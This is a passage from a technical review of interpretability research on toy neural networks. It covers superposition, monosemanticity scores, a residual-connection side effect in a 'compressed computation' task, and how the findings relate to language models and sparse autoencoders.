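| 1.0 | more than 99% | 0.84 |

The best output is nearly flat up to a reading of 0.4, rises steeply until 0.8 and then rises more slowly, much like the two-neuron curve. A straight line from 0 at a reading of 0.4 to 0.84 at a reading of 1 would be too high at 0.6, where it gives 0.28, and too low at 0.8, where it gives 0.56. Two neurons with *v*₁ = 1.7 and *v*₂ = −1 would come close to the best output at both 0.8 and 1.

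These figures come from treating each reading in isolation and assuming that the interference is normally distributed and the same for every feature. Assuming a normal distribution makes the higher readings look more reliable than they are, because large values of the interference are more common when only about eight features are active. Correcting for this numerically changes the probabilities at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to about 6%, 28% and 74%. The best output still has the same general shape, but the second bend becomes more gradual.

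Jermyn and colleagues attribute the small shortfall at high strengths to the remaining chance that the feature is absent. In this calculation, that chance accounts for only a small part of the shortfall. Most of the shortfall at a reading of 1 comes from the upper limit on feature strength. No feature can be stronger than 1, so when a feature is present and the reading is 1, the feature is usually somewhat weaker than 1 and interference has raised the reading. Its average strength is about 0.84.

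### What changes when features are rarer

Jermyn and colleagues also examined a network trained at ε = 1/256, where an average input has two active features instead of eight. The first bend moved from about 0.4 to 0.3 and the second from about 0.8 to 0.6. The outputs for strong features were closer to the true values.

Making all the features rarer has two opposing effects on the bends. It lowers the prior odds that any given feature is present, which should move the bends up. If the interference stayed the same, a reading of 0.6 would mean the feature was present only 13% of the time, compared with 37% before. But rarer features also halve the standard deviation of the interference, to about 0.10, which should move the bends down. The second effect is much larger, so the bends should move down overall, as they did.

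The thicker tails of the interference matter even more here because so few features contribute to it. If the interference were normally distributed, a reading of 0.6 would almost certainly be real, and the second bend would seem unnecessarily high. With the thicker tails, the probability that a reading is real is about 3% at the first bend and about 80% at the second, close to the 6% and 74% at the corresponding bends for ε = 1/64.

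The agreement is good evidence for the interference explanation, which was not fitted to the bends. But the published plots cover only four features from one network and two from the other. The networks also differed in how quickly their biases decayed during training. Every plotted input had only one active feature, so the plots don't show the neurons filtering out interference. A stronger test would replace the hidden layer with the proposed curves and compare the losses on ordinary inputs.

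### The neurons that respond to everything

The positive-bias neurons respond to most features. For most features, their combined contribution starts very near zero and rises almost linearly with the feature's strength, with a slope between 0.09 and 0.16.

Jermyn and colleagues multiplied the random projection by the input and output weights of these neurons, leaving out the ReLU, to see the whole map from feature values to outputs. The result is a 512-by-512 matrix. Its singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions, were all either zero or between 0.99 and 1.03.

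The researchers describe this as a low-rank version of the identity, the matrix that returns every vector unchanged. With 64 inputs, a linear map can return at most the part of the feature list that lies in 64 of its 512 directions, as a projection matrix does.

Each feature's slope is an entry on the diagonal of this matrix, so the reported slopes can be checked. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) calls these entries leverage scores and gives a short proof that they add up to the number of dimensions. Their average here should therefore be 64/512 = 0.125, the middle of the reported range. If the entries of the random projection are normally distributed, about nine in ten slopes should fall between 0.09 and 0.16.

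Some features are also harder to read than others because their leverage is lower. Borobia and colleagues show that if a linear reading gives a feature a weight of 1, the squared weights on all the other features must total at least 1/*h* − 1, where *h* is the feature's leverage. This minimum is about 10 for a leverage of 0.09 and about 5 for 0.16. The best bends should therefore be slightly higher for features with low leverage. An experimenter could check this using the existing networks.

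### Why a linear copy is useful

Jermyn and colleagues suggest that the positive-bias neurons mainly raise each feature's output. The monosemantic neurons output exactly zero for weak readings, but the best output is slightly above zero because there is always some chance that the feature is present.

This explains why a small positive slope might help, but not why the slope is as large as 0.125. At a reading of 0.2, that slope adds 0.025, while the best output in the earlier table is 0.003.

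The squared-error loss gives a more exact reason. Many feature lists **f** could produce a given input **x**, and the best output is their average, weighted by how probable each one is. Each list satisfies *P***f** = **x**, so their average does too. This determines the best output in the 64 directions that the input preserves, where it equals the true feature list and a linear map with a gain of 1 can reproduce it without error. The nonlinear neurons are needed only to estimate the feature list in the other 448 directions.

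If the monosemantic neurons contribute nothing in the 64 known directions, this argument predicts singular values of 1, very close to the measured ones. Jermyn and colleagues don't report whether these neurons contribute in those directions, but the output weights would show it.

It also explains why the number of these neurons stays close to the number of input dimensions (65 for 64, 33 for 32 and 130 for 128). More neurons could not raise the rank of the map, because the input has only *d* dimensions.

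Jermyn and colleagues could not explain why the number is always slightly larger than *d*. The linear solution constructed earlier suggests one reason. It also used an extra neuron to cancel the constants that positive biases add, and the researchers found that these constants almost exactly cancel in the trained network. With only 64 neurons, the 64 output patterns would have to be linearly independent to cover 64 directions, so no combination of positive biases could make the constants cancel without at least one more neuron.

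That accounts for 65 and 33 but gives a minimum of 129 for the widest input, one fewer than the 130 observed. The extra neuron might result from the bias cut-off used for counting, or training might not have found the solution with the fewest neurons.

### Low scores in networks that researchers understand

The neurons in this group have nearly the lowest possible monosemanticity scores. For example, if one had a bias of 0.5 and weights on the 512 features with a standard deviation of 0.125, its responses to the single-feature probes would add up to about 256. The largest response would be about 0.9, so the neuron would score about 0.003. The minimum for a neuron that responds to anything is 0.002.

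As long as all 65 neurons stay switched on, they never reach the ReLU's bend, so they have no privileged basis. Their individual responses are therefore largely arbitrary, and only the group has a clear function. Searching for a better label for each neuron would not help.

A designer could replace all 65 neurons with a direct linear connection from the input to the output. This would remove the polysemantic neurons without changing what the network computes. The score therefore measures how well a network can be understood by labelling its neurons one at a time, and a network can also be understood in other ways.

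Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim provide a clearer example, because monosemantic neurons don't perform most of their network's computation. The network has 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 features. Training with the usual squared error produced a network that computed the ReLU perfectly for half of the features and not at all for the rest. Training on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, produced one that computed it about equally well for all 100.

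In the second network, each feature strongly activates a particular set of five to seven neurons, called its codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, so its monosemanticity score would be about 0.1. The output layer approximately inverts the input weights to recover each feature from its codeword. As in the decoder, interference makes the outputs too small. When a single feature is active and positive, its output averages 0.81 times the correct value.

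The researchers tested this explanation by changing the network:

- They moved the activations produced by one feature onto the codeword of another feature with a codeword of the same length. The largest output was then always the second feature's.
- They replaced all the weights with a formula that used the codewords and three numbers. The loss was about 1.13 times that of the trained network, whereas ignoring half of the features gave a loss about 28 times as large.

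Shi and colleagues distinguish evidence that a simpler description can replace part of a network from evidence that the description predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to. The formula provides the first kind of evidence, and the codeword swap provides the second. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's explanation is still incomplete, because they do not fully understand the variation among the individual weights. But they tested it more directly than Jermyn and colleagues tested theirs, even though no neuron in the network would count as monosemantic.

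This kind of success varies across other small networks. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, report complete explanations of several trained networks that compute Boolean expressions (combinations of true and false values) with neurons shared between features. They looked for codes in the pattern of positive and negative weights. Gibson's *neural networks learn bloom filters* (2026) studies a small network that behaves like a Bloom filter, a data structure that records which items are present using overlapping patterns of bits. The post gives a fair amount of evidence about the network's mechanism but no complete explanation.

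Reviews of the field also treat the neuron as only one possible unit of explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that networks do not naturally divide into components such as neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives polysemanticity as a reason to look for other units. It calls a neuron polysemantic only if changing its activations affects the behaviour associated with each concept it responds to, a causal requirement that the score does not have.

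### The networks that remain unexplained

Jermyn and colleagues had no such explanation for their heavily polysemantic decoders. Neurons with low scores may therefore be implementing a simple linear map, a shared code or a computation that nobody has worked out.

The argument about the best output applies to any good decoder, so the heavily polysemantic networks should also reproduce the 64 known directions with a gain close to 1. That leaves the harder part, what they do in the other 448 directions. Their neurons must together estimate which features are active, without giving each feature its own neuron.

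Jermyn and colleagues did not analyse the other two tasks this way either. They expect a similar analysis to work for the absolute-value task and are less hopeful about the heavily polysemantic networks. The re-projector can use the same hidden neurons as a decoder, so the same bends are a reasonable guess, though a trained re-projector might use another method.

The absolute-value task is a more informative test of the explanation for the always-on neurons. A linear copy of the input doesn't help with this task, so if that explanation is right, a group of always-on neurons should be of little use in the most monosemantic networks for it.

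## When the network solves a different problem from the one intended

A toy task can test an interpretation only if the network solves the problem the experimenter had in mind. Experimenters can easily take this for granted because they choose the features, the targets and the architecture. In 2025, researchers described a network of 50 neurons that seemed to compute 100 functions. A later analysis traced its apparent success to a side effect of the architecture.

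### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

Computation in superposition means computing more nonlinear functions than a layer has neurons, as in the absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun and colleagues wanted a network that does something similar so they could test a method that splits a network's weights into components, ideally one for each function. They chose functions that have to share neurons because they thought networks trained on realistic tasks might often work this way.

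The task has 100 features. Each is active with a small probability ε, and when active, its value is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. For a feature with value *f*ᵢ, the network should output *f*ᵢ + ReLU(*f*ᵢ).

A fixed random matrix *W*_E gives each feature a direction of length 1 in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and the input is the sum of the active features' directions, scaled by their values. The 50 neurons take this vector as input, and a residual connection adds the unchanged vector to their output. The network's output for a feature is the inner product of the resulting vector with that feature's direction. The residual connection should therefore supply the feature's value, *f*ᵢ, which leaves the neurons to supply ReLU(*f*ᵢ).

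Without sharing, 50 neurons can compute the ReLU exactly for 50 features and ignore the other 50. An ignored feature causes no error when its value is negative, because the ReLU is then 0. When its value is positive, the average squared error is 1/3. Each ignored feature therefore has an average error of 1/6 on the inputs where it is active, and the average over all 100 features is

½ × 1/6 = 1/12 ≈ 0.0833.

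The trained network reached about 0.06. Its weights also did not favor half of the features over the rest, since several neurons contributed to each output. Both observations suggested computation in superposition.

Braun and colleagues suspected that their network's solution depended less on the rarity of features than computation in superposition should. They could not settle whether it was computation in superposition, so they called it "compressed computation".

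### What the residual connection added

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the residual connection supplies more than *f*ᵢ. Write **w**ᵢ for the direction of feature *i*, which is row *i* of *W*_E. The residual connection contributes

**w**ᵢ · Σ *f*ⱼ**w**ⱼ = *f*ᵢ + Σ *f*ⱼ(**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ), with the second sum over all *j* ≠ *i*.

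The extra sum is interference from the other active features. Subtracting the whole contribution from the target gives the values that the neurons must supply:

ReLU(**f**) + *M***f**, where *M* = *I* − *W*_E*W*_Eᵀ.

Here *I* is the identity matrix. The mixing matrix *M* has zeros on its diagonal, and its other entries are the overlaps between feature directions with their signs reversed. The network is thus equivalent to one without a residual connection, trained on targets that include *M***f**, a term nobody intended the neurons to compute.

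The overlaps are small, with a standard deviation of 1/√1000, or about 0.032, but each active feature affects 99 other outputs. A network that computed all 100 ReLUs perfectly would have a loss of about 0.033 if it left out the mixing term. The half-and-half solution would have a loss of about 0.116 instead of 0.083. The mixing term therefore seems to make the task harder.

But it also allows a lower loss. The following calculation, which is not in the papers, starts from the same width limit as for the decoder. 50 neurons can produce variation in at most 50 of the 100 output directions. With clean targets, every direction has the same variance, so the network must leave at least half of the total variance unexplained. The minimum loss is therefore 1/12 − ε/32, which is almost exactly the half-and-half baseline when features are rare. So 50 neurons cannot reach a loss of 0.06 on clean targets,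 with or without superposition.

The mixing term makes the target's variance differ between directions. Along a direction in which *M* multiplies vectors by μ, the variance is proportional to (1 + μ)² + μ², where the first term comes from positive feature values and the second from negative ones. With 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, μ ranges from about −0.73 to 0.53. A network can use its 50 output directions to represent those with the largest variance and ignore the rest. This lowers the minimum loss to about 0.057, close to the trained network's 0.06.

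### Testing the explanation

Bhagat and colleagues trained the equivalent plain network, which let them change *M* directly. A random mixing matrix, unrelated to any embedding, produced the same kind of advantage. A random symmetric matrix matched the original results almost exactly. When they set *M* to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs.

They also varied the size of *M*. The loss fell as the standard deviation of *M*'s entries rose from 0 to about 0.03, and then increased again. This fits the calculation, because the inequality between directions grows in proportion to the size of *M*, while the extra variance grows with the square of that size.

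The original overlaps were about 0.032, almost exactly the size that gave the greatest advantage. Braun and colleagues had chosen 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the baseline there, while smaller spaces gave worse results. They may therefore have chosen a setting where the side effect was especially helpful.

Another possible explanation was that the mixing term only helped training find a good solution, which would then also work without it. Bhagat and colleagues tested this by training a network with the mixing term and then continuing its training on clean targets. The loss immediately returned to the baseline, which suggested that the solution depended on the mixing term. The weights were further evidence of this, since the neurons mostly read from and wrote to the 50 directions with the largest μ.

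Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs without error bars. The full mechanism is still unclear. Bhagat and colleagues built a network by hand from a factorisation of *M* alone, which beat the baseline but did not match the trained network.

The clean-target result removes the evidence for computation in superposition, but it doesn't show that features never share neurons. A network that shared its 50 neurons among all 100 features would also fail to beat 0.0833, because no network with 50 neurons can. A researcher has to look at the error on each feature to find out whether features share neurons.

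Bhagat and colleagues could also explain the dependence on sparsity. Networks trained with ε below about 0.05 spread each feature over several neurons. Those trained with ε above about 0.2 assigned one neuron each to half of the features and produced a roughly constant output for the others. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the feature frequency it was trained on, so they could not see how badly a solution for rare features performed on common ones.

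The episode also weakened the original test of the weight-splitting method. The method had found components that each seemed to compute one of the 100 functions, but this was a success only if the network really worked that way.

### Why the loss matters

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, so the targets became exactly ReLU(**f**). Training with squared error then gave the half-and-half solution described earlier, while training with the fourth power of the error gave a solution that serves all 100 features.

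They measured how evenly the error was spread by dividing its standard deviation across features by its mean. If half of the features have no error and the others all have the same error, the result is 1. Squared error gave 0.999. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 gave values between 0.028 and 0.046, and changing the random seed moved these by at most 0.003. Any exponent from 2.5 to 8 therefore seems to work.

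A small case with two features and one neuron shows why. Suppose that exactly one feature is active, with a value of 1. If the neuron serves only the first feature, the squared error is 0 when that feature is active and 1 when the other is, so the average is ½. If the neuron responds to both features and contributes half of its response to each output, both outputs are wrong by ½. The total squared error is again ½, so squared error gives no reason to share the neuron. With fourth powers, the dedicated neuron still has an average error of ½, but the shared neuron has an error of

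(½)⁴ + (½)⁴ = ⅛.

The same reasoning extends to 100 features and 50 neurons. Let *s* be the fraction of the correct value that appears in an active feature's own output, averaged over features. When a feature occurs alone, the average squared error over all outputs must be at least

(1 − 2*s* + 2*s*²)/6.

This is lowest at *s* = ½, where it equals the 0.0833 baseline. The network trained on fourth powers has *s* = 0.81, so its squared error is at least 0.115, which is 38% higher than that of a network that ignores half of its task. Its errors are mostly many small false signals, which fourth powers make negligible. A false signal of 0.1 adds 0.01 to a sum of squares but only 0.0001 to a sum of fourth powers.

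In this network, a feature's input weights average 0.34 on the five to seven neurons of its codeword and −0.02 on the others. Those two weights and the scale of the output matrix are the three numbers in the formula described earlier. The formula makes the output matrix proportional to the pseudoinverse of the input matrix (the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square).

The particular codewords hardly matter. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also built networks from codewords they generated themselves, with five neurons per feature. With random codewords, the loss was 1.90 times the trained network's. Using every neuron equally often and reducing the overlaps between codewords lowered this to 1.12 times. These results are good evidence for the explanation, since the networks did not copy the trained network's codewords.

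Restoring the random embedding without the residual connection also made no difference. So the random directions were harmless by themselves, and the problem came from the interference that the residual connection added to the targets.

The experiment shows that training can find computation in superposition, but the researchers chose a loss that favours it. The main training of language models uses cross-entropy, which measures how much probability they give to the correct next token, rather than squared errors or fourth powers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested a larger version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons. Its errors were again evenly spread, with a value of 0.06, but they did not check whether it used the same kind of code.

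### Other codes that networks learn

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on a task with many more outputs. The input has 100 binary features, with exactly three on at a time, and the network must compute the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs. Most of the networks had only 1,000 hidden neurons.

Only three pairs have both features on, so a network that always outputs 0 is right for 99.9% of them all. The loss therefore needed adjusting here too, and Newgas weighted the errors so that the groups of pairs with zero, one and two active features counted equally.

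In the trained networks, each neuron's input weights were all close to one of two values, such as 0.1 and −0.25. For any pair of features, the neurons then fall into four groups, depending on which weight they have on each feature. The table gives each group's response with a bias of 0.05, ignoring all other features.

| Weights on the two features | Neither on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both on |
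|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the top and bottom rows, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. The other active feature adds noise, which the network reduces by averaging over many neurons, and every neuron contributes to every pair.

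This differs from the construction in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), where each neuron reads only a few features. Newgas argues that the dense version can be more accurate when few features are active, because it averages over more neurons, although his estimate relies on several approximations. The networks used dense weights even when they had 4,950 neurons, enough to give each pair of features its own neuron, so a shortage of neurons can't be the only reason that pairs share them here.

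With ten or more active features, some of these networks add the features in a pair instead of computing the intended AND. They output roughly 0.4 times the number of active features in the pair, which gives 0.8 when both are on and 0.4 when only one is.

Even a successful output is weak evidence of what the hidden neurons learned in training. Newgas left the input weights at their random starting values, trained only the output weights, and found a similar readout pattern. Training the input weights as well improved the loss only by a constant factor.

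In *neural networks learn bloom filters*, Gibson trained a small network to report which few tokens were active out of a vocabulary much larger than the number of dimensions available to represent them. The network gave each token a sparse binary pattern. Its hidden layer approximately marked every position used by any active token, and the network computed its outputs from these marks. This resembles the codewords that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found, although Gibson's network only had to identify which tokens were active, not how strongly.

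Such sharing has limits. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Adler and Shavit construct networks that compute any chosen list of *m* pairwise ANDs with on the order of √*m* log *m* neurons, and prove that no design of fixed depth and precision can do much better for every possible list. Shi and colleagues point out that this lower bound does not apply to a network built for one particular list. Li, Jiang and colleagues show in *The Ball and the Box* (2026) that the required width also depends on how errors are counted.

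### A score that favours the wrong network

The monosemanticity score *r* would rank these networks in the wrong order. In the half-and-half solution, each neuron responds to one feature, so every neuron scores 1, although the network ignores half its task. In the network that handles all 100 features, the neurons score about 0.1. A neuron with the weights in Newgas's example responds equally to about 75 features when each appears alone, so it would score about 0.013.

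The score correctly describes how many features affect each neuron. But the intended solution to these tasks uses polysemantic neurons, so a researcher who treats a low score as a failure would reject the networks that work.

### Checks for a testbed

A researcher can guard against these mistakes by calculating how well a network could do without superposition and the lowest loss that any network of the same size could reach. Braun and colleagues had a baseline without superposition, but only the lowest possible loss would have shown that a loss of 0.06 was impossible on clean targets. Jermyn and colleagues mainly compared trained networks with one another, so they had no baseline without superposition for their three tasks. The earlier calculations fill part of this gap, with a linear limit of 12.5% for the decoder and re-projector and 0% for absolute values. Jermyn and colleagues also needed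 one less, because most of their networks had at least two neurons per feature, so features did not have to share neurons.

The targets should contain only the intended function. Experimenters can check this by subtracting from the targets everything that reaches the output without passing through the neurons, and examining what is left. Jermyn and colleagues' tasks pass this check because their networks have no residual connection. The random projection *P* changes the input but adds nothing to the targets. The re-projector's targets are mixtures of features, but the experimenters intended that mixing.

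Researchers also need to break down the loss by feature, since the same total can come from learning half of the features perfectly or all of them partially. They should include the false signals that each feature causes in other outputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plot each feature's error only for inputs where that feature is positive. By this measure, their network is far better than the half-and-half solution, although its total squared error must be higher when features occur alone. Jermyn and colleagues compared networks by total loss, so their narrow networks, which had equal losses after different starts, may not have learned the same features equally well.

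A network built by hand from the proposed explanation should match the trained one, because a hand-built network can solve the task correctly in a different way from the trained network. *Computation in superposition two handcrafted models* built a network that recognised valid pairs of first names and surnames, but a trained network only partly used the same mechanism. Elhage and colleagues could compare their smallest absolute-value network with an exact solution that uses two neurons per feature. Jermyn and colleagues explained the response curves of several features, but they did not build a decoder from those curves and compare its loss with the trained network's.

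## What the results do and do not show about language models

Jermyn and colleagues could often make their toy networks monosemantic without raising the loss. The same may not be possible for a language model, because the toy tasks rest on assumptions that language models don't meet. In these tasks, the features are independent, each has one fixed direction, and the experimenter has the full list. The network has one hidden layer, minimises squared error and sees new examples at every training step.

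The most direct test of whether the toy results transfer to language models came from some of the same researchers. Jermyn and Schiefer were on the Anthropic team behind *Towards Monosemanticity*, which describes several failed attempts to train language models with monosemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues attribute the failures to the loss function.

### Why cross-entropy favours shared neurons

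The attempts relied on sparse activations, which Elhage and colleagues had suggested as a way to build models without superposition. In the most extreme version, only one neuron in the layer could be active at a time. This makes superposition impossible, because every activation lies along a single neuron's axis and different axes never overlap, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

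Bricken and colleagues explain this with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each is always followed by its own next token. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, averaged over the inputs.

If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron is on. When it is off, the model must divide its prediction equally among the other three tokens, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. A polysemantic neuron that fires for both A and B gives a lower average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, because the model always has two tokens left to choose from.

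Squared error gives a different answer. The table also includes a calculation for the same model with this loss, using a target of 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others.

| What the neuron fires for | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The tie also holds for numbers of features other than four. With *N* equally common features, the neuron lowers the squared error by 1/*N*, however many features it fires for. The reduction in cross-entropy is greater when the neuron's firing is less predictable, and it is largest when the neuron fires half the time. With 1,000 features, a neuron that fires for one feature lowers the cross-entropy by about 0.008, while one that fires for 500 lowers it by 0.69.

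The argument holds only if features are rare. If A made up 70% of the inputs and the other three 10% each, a neuron for A alone would have a lower cross-entropy (0.33) than one for A and B (0.44). Most features of text are far rarer than that, so this exception probably matters little. There must also be fewer neurons than features, because with four neurons each feature could have its own and the loss would be zero.

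Real neurons vary in strength and many fire at once, so the example shows the direction of the pressure but not its size. It still changes how we should read the toy results. In the narrowest decoders, which had far fewer neurons than features, Jermyn and colleagues found the same loss whether or not training started with negative biases. Squared error may be one reason the losses were the same, and language models don't train on squared error. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic, and they turned to finding features in models that had already been trained.

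### Features that occur together

The words "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage. In the toy tasks, such pairs don't exist, and any overlap between two feature directions is a source of error.

Prieto and colleagues kept a known list of features but took the correlations between them from real text. The features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding stop words and prepositions. Each input records which of these words occur in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. A network like Elhage and colleagues' first one then compresses and reconstructs the input.

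Overlap can help when two features always have the same value. Suppose they share one dimension, which stores (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/√2. Dividing this by √2 gives (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/2, the correct value for both. Half of each reading comes from the other feature. That half is interference by the usual definition, but here it is part of the correct value. It would be noise if the features were independent.

Sharing in this way can also be done with smaller weights. A network that keeps features apart and filters the interference with a ReLU needs squared weights that add up to roughly the number of features it represents. If it relies on correlations instead, the total only has to equal the number of dimensions, so weight decay favours this solution.

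The experiments are consistent with this. In a network with 200 dimensions, the directions of related words, such as sports terms or proper names, formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but became stronger again when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The twelve months formed a circle, with words such as "summer" near the months they occur with. Researchers have found both clusters and circles of months in language models, and neither follows from the assumption that features are independent.

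This is good evidence that the independence assumption matters for directions. It is less informative about neurons, because the middle layer of this network has no nonlinearity. But it suggests a problem with the monosemanticity score. In a language model, a neuron that fires for "Christmas" may well fire for "December" too. The score would count two features, although few people would call the neuron polysemantic, because the features are closely related. This problem does not arise in Jermyn and colleagues' tasks, because no feature is related to any other.

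### One direction each, from a complete list

Some concepts may not have a single direction. In work that Shi and colleagues review, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models represent days, months and years as circles in two-dimensional planes. When they replaced the activation within such a plane, the model's answers changed on two tasks about dates, so the model uses the circle for those tasks. Prieto and colleagues' result allows another reading, in which each month is an ordinary feature with its own direction and the circle comes from correlations among these features. Shi and colleagues regard the question as unsettled.

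Features arranged in a circle are hard for single neurons to separate. If the twelve months are spaced evenly on a circle, the directions of neighbouring months have a cosine similarity of 0.87. A neuron aligned with March needs a bias of about −0.87 to avoid firing for February and April, which leaves a response to March of only 0.13. A neuron with a stronger response to March would also fire for several neighbouring months. Its score would be low, although "early spring" might describe it well.

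It is also hard to say when a list of features is complete, because the number that researchers find tends to depend on how many they look for. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a single unit for scientists that splits into separate units for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer when the method has more units available. A neuron that fires for all three counts as monosemantic if the list has one feature for scientists, but not if it has a separate feature for each person.

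Some evidence suggests that a more stable count exists. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a language model with about 67 million parameters into simple components. They repeated this with half, twice and four times as many components available, and each time roughly 6,500 to 7,000 remained in use after training. These components are parts of a computation, not features of the input, so they can't serve as the missing list of features. But the result makes it less likely that every such count just reflects the researcher's choice.

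### More layers and repeated text

In the toy tasks, a feature is present in the input and a single layer of neurons detects it, but several layers of a deep network may build a feature together. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a feature's direction drifted from layer to layer. It is unclear whether the layers were still forming the feature or only amplifying one that an early layer had finished. A single-layer test can't distinguish these cases, and a neuron that looks incomplete on its own may perform one step of a longer computation.

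Language models also have residual connections, like the one that misled researchers in the compressed-computation task. These connections may remove the need for always-on neurons like those in Jermyn and colleagues' decoders, so the number in the toy networks probably isn't a good guide to the number in a language model.

The least studied assumption is that every example is new. Text collections contain repeated passages, such as licences and famous quotations. In Olah's experiment with absolute values, a single repeated input was enough to produce a neuron for an unlisted combination of features. A language model could in principle acquire neurons for repeated passages in the same way. How often this happens is an open question, since Olah's network was tiny and had a penalty on activity.

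### What neurons in language models look like

Neurons that respond mainly to one feature and more weakly to others do seem to appear in real models as well as in the toy networks. Elhage and colleagues saw them in both.

The resemblance between the toy-task results and language models is encouraging but loose. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who compared the inputs that most strongly activate neurons with those that most strongly activate random directions. The inputs for random directions showed coherent patterns about as often as the inputs for neurons. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has one main feature.

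Tests that use labelled text are more reliable. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) searched the Pythia family of language models for neurons that detect any of more than 100 properties. According to Shi and colleagues, single neurons in the middle layers could detect French text or program code. Removing the French neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A neuron can evidently have a clear label without having much effect on the model's performance.

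The early layers looked more like the shared codes in some toy networks. A single neuron there responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated word sequences. For one compound, summing the activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other combinations tested. These groups of neurons resemble the codewords in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, where a feature is identified by the group of neurons it activates. The resemblance is only partial, because Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that an early layer represents more features than it has neurons.

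Researchers disagree about how useful neurons are for explaining a whole behaviour. Shi and colleagues report a comparison by Marks and colleagues (2025), who traced how a small Pythia model makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 units from sparse autoencoders, which estimate features from a model's activations, explained most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title. Even if that is right, the neurons need not be monosemantic, because a behaviour can depend on a few neurons that each have many other functions.

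Another group has returned to the idea of training models that are easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models in which most weights are zero. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a comparable loss on text. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the model was relying on it.

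This result fits the toy experiments, in which networks with similar losses could have very different neurons. It also gives some reason to be less pessimistic than Bricken and colleagues. They limited how many neurons could fire, whereas these models have few connections, which limits how many inputs each neuron can read directly. But the cross-entropy argument still applies. If features outnumber neurons, a model may reach a lower loss when a neuron with few connections represents several features, and finding a small circuit doesn't rule this out.

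A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This is in one way a stricter kind of interpretability than the toy tasks tested, since a neuron has many weights, but it is also weaker in that one weight can take part in several circuits and do something different in each.

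According to Shi and colleagues, Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons in smaller networks into several with fewer connections each, keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. On logical tasks this made the neurons less polysemantic and the networks more accurate, and even random splits gave much of the gain. Jermyn and colleagues had found that leaving out random connections did more harm than good. The two results may conflict, or the difference may come from the tasks, since the random projection in the toy decoder spreads every feature over all 64 inputs.

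### Sparse autoencoders

After giving up on monosemantic neurons, Bricken and colleagues left the language model as it was and trained a second network to find its features. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations of one layer, **x**, and computes

**z** = ReLU(*W*ₑ(**x** − **c**) + **b**).

The autoencoder then reconstructs the activations as *W*_d**z** + **c**. **b** and **c** are biases, and each column of *W*_d is the direction of a candidate feature. **z** usually has many more units than **x** has dimensions. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus an L1 penalty, which keeps all but a few units inactive on any input.

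Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 units on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They concentrated on an autoencoder with 4,096 units, which were easier to interpret than the model's neurons.

A sparse autoencoder satisfies several of the toy assumptions that a language model violates. It has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, it trains on squared error, and it has so much data that it rarely needs to repeat an example. In the toy tasks' terms, it is a re-projector whose target is its own input. Copying would solve that task without using the nonlinearity, which is why the autoencoder needs a penalty on activity. The toy results may therefore be a better guide to these autoencoders than to the language models they are meant to explain. Bricken and colleagues similarly note that squared error avoids, for the autoencoder,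 the problem that cross-entropy creates for the language model.

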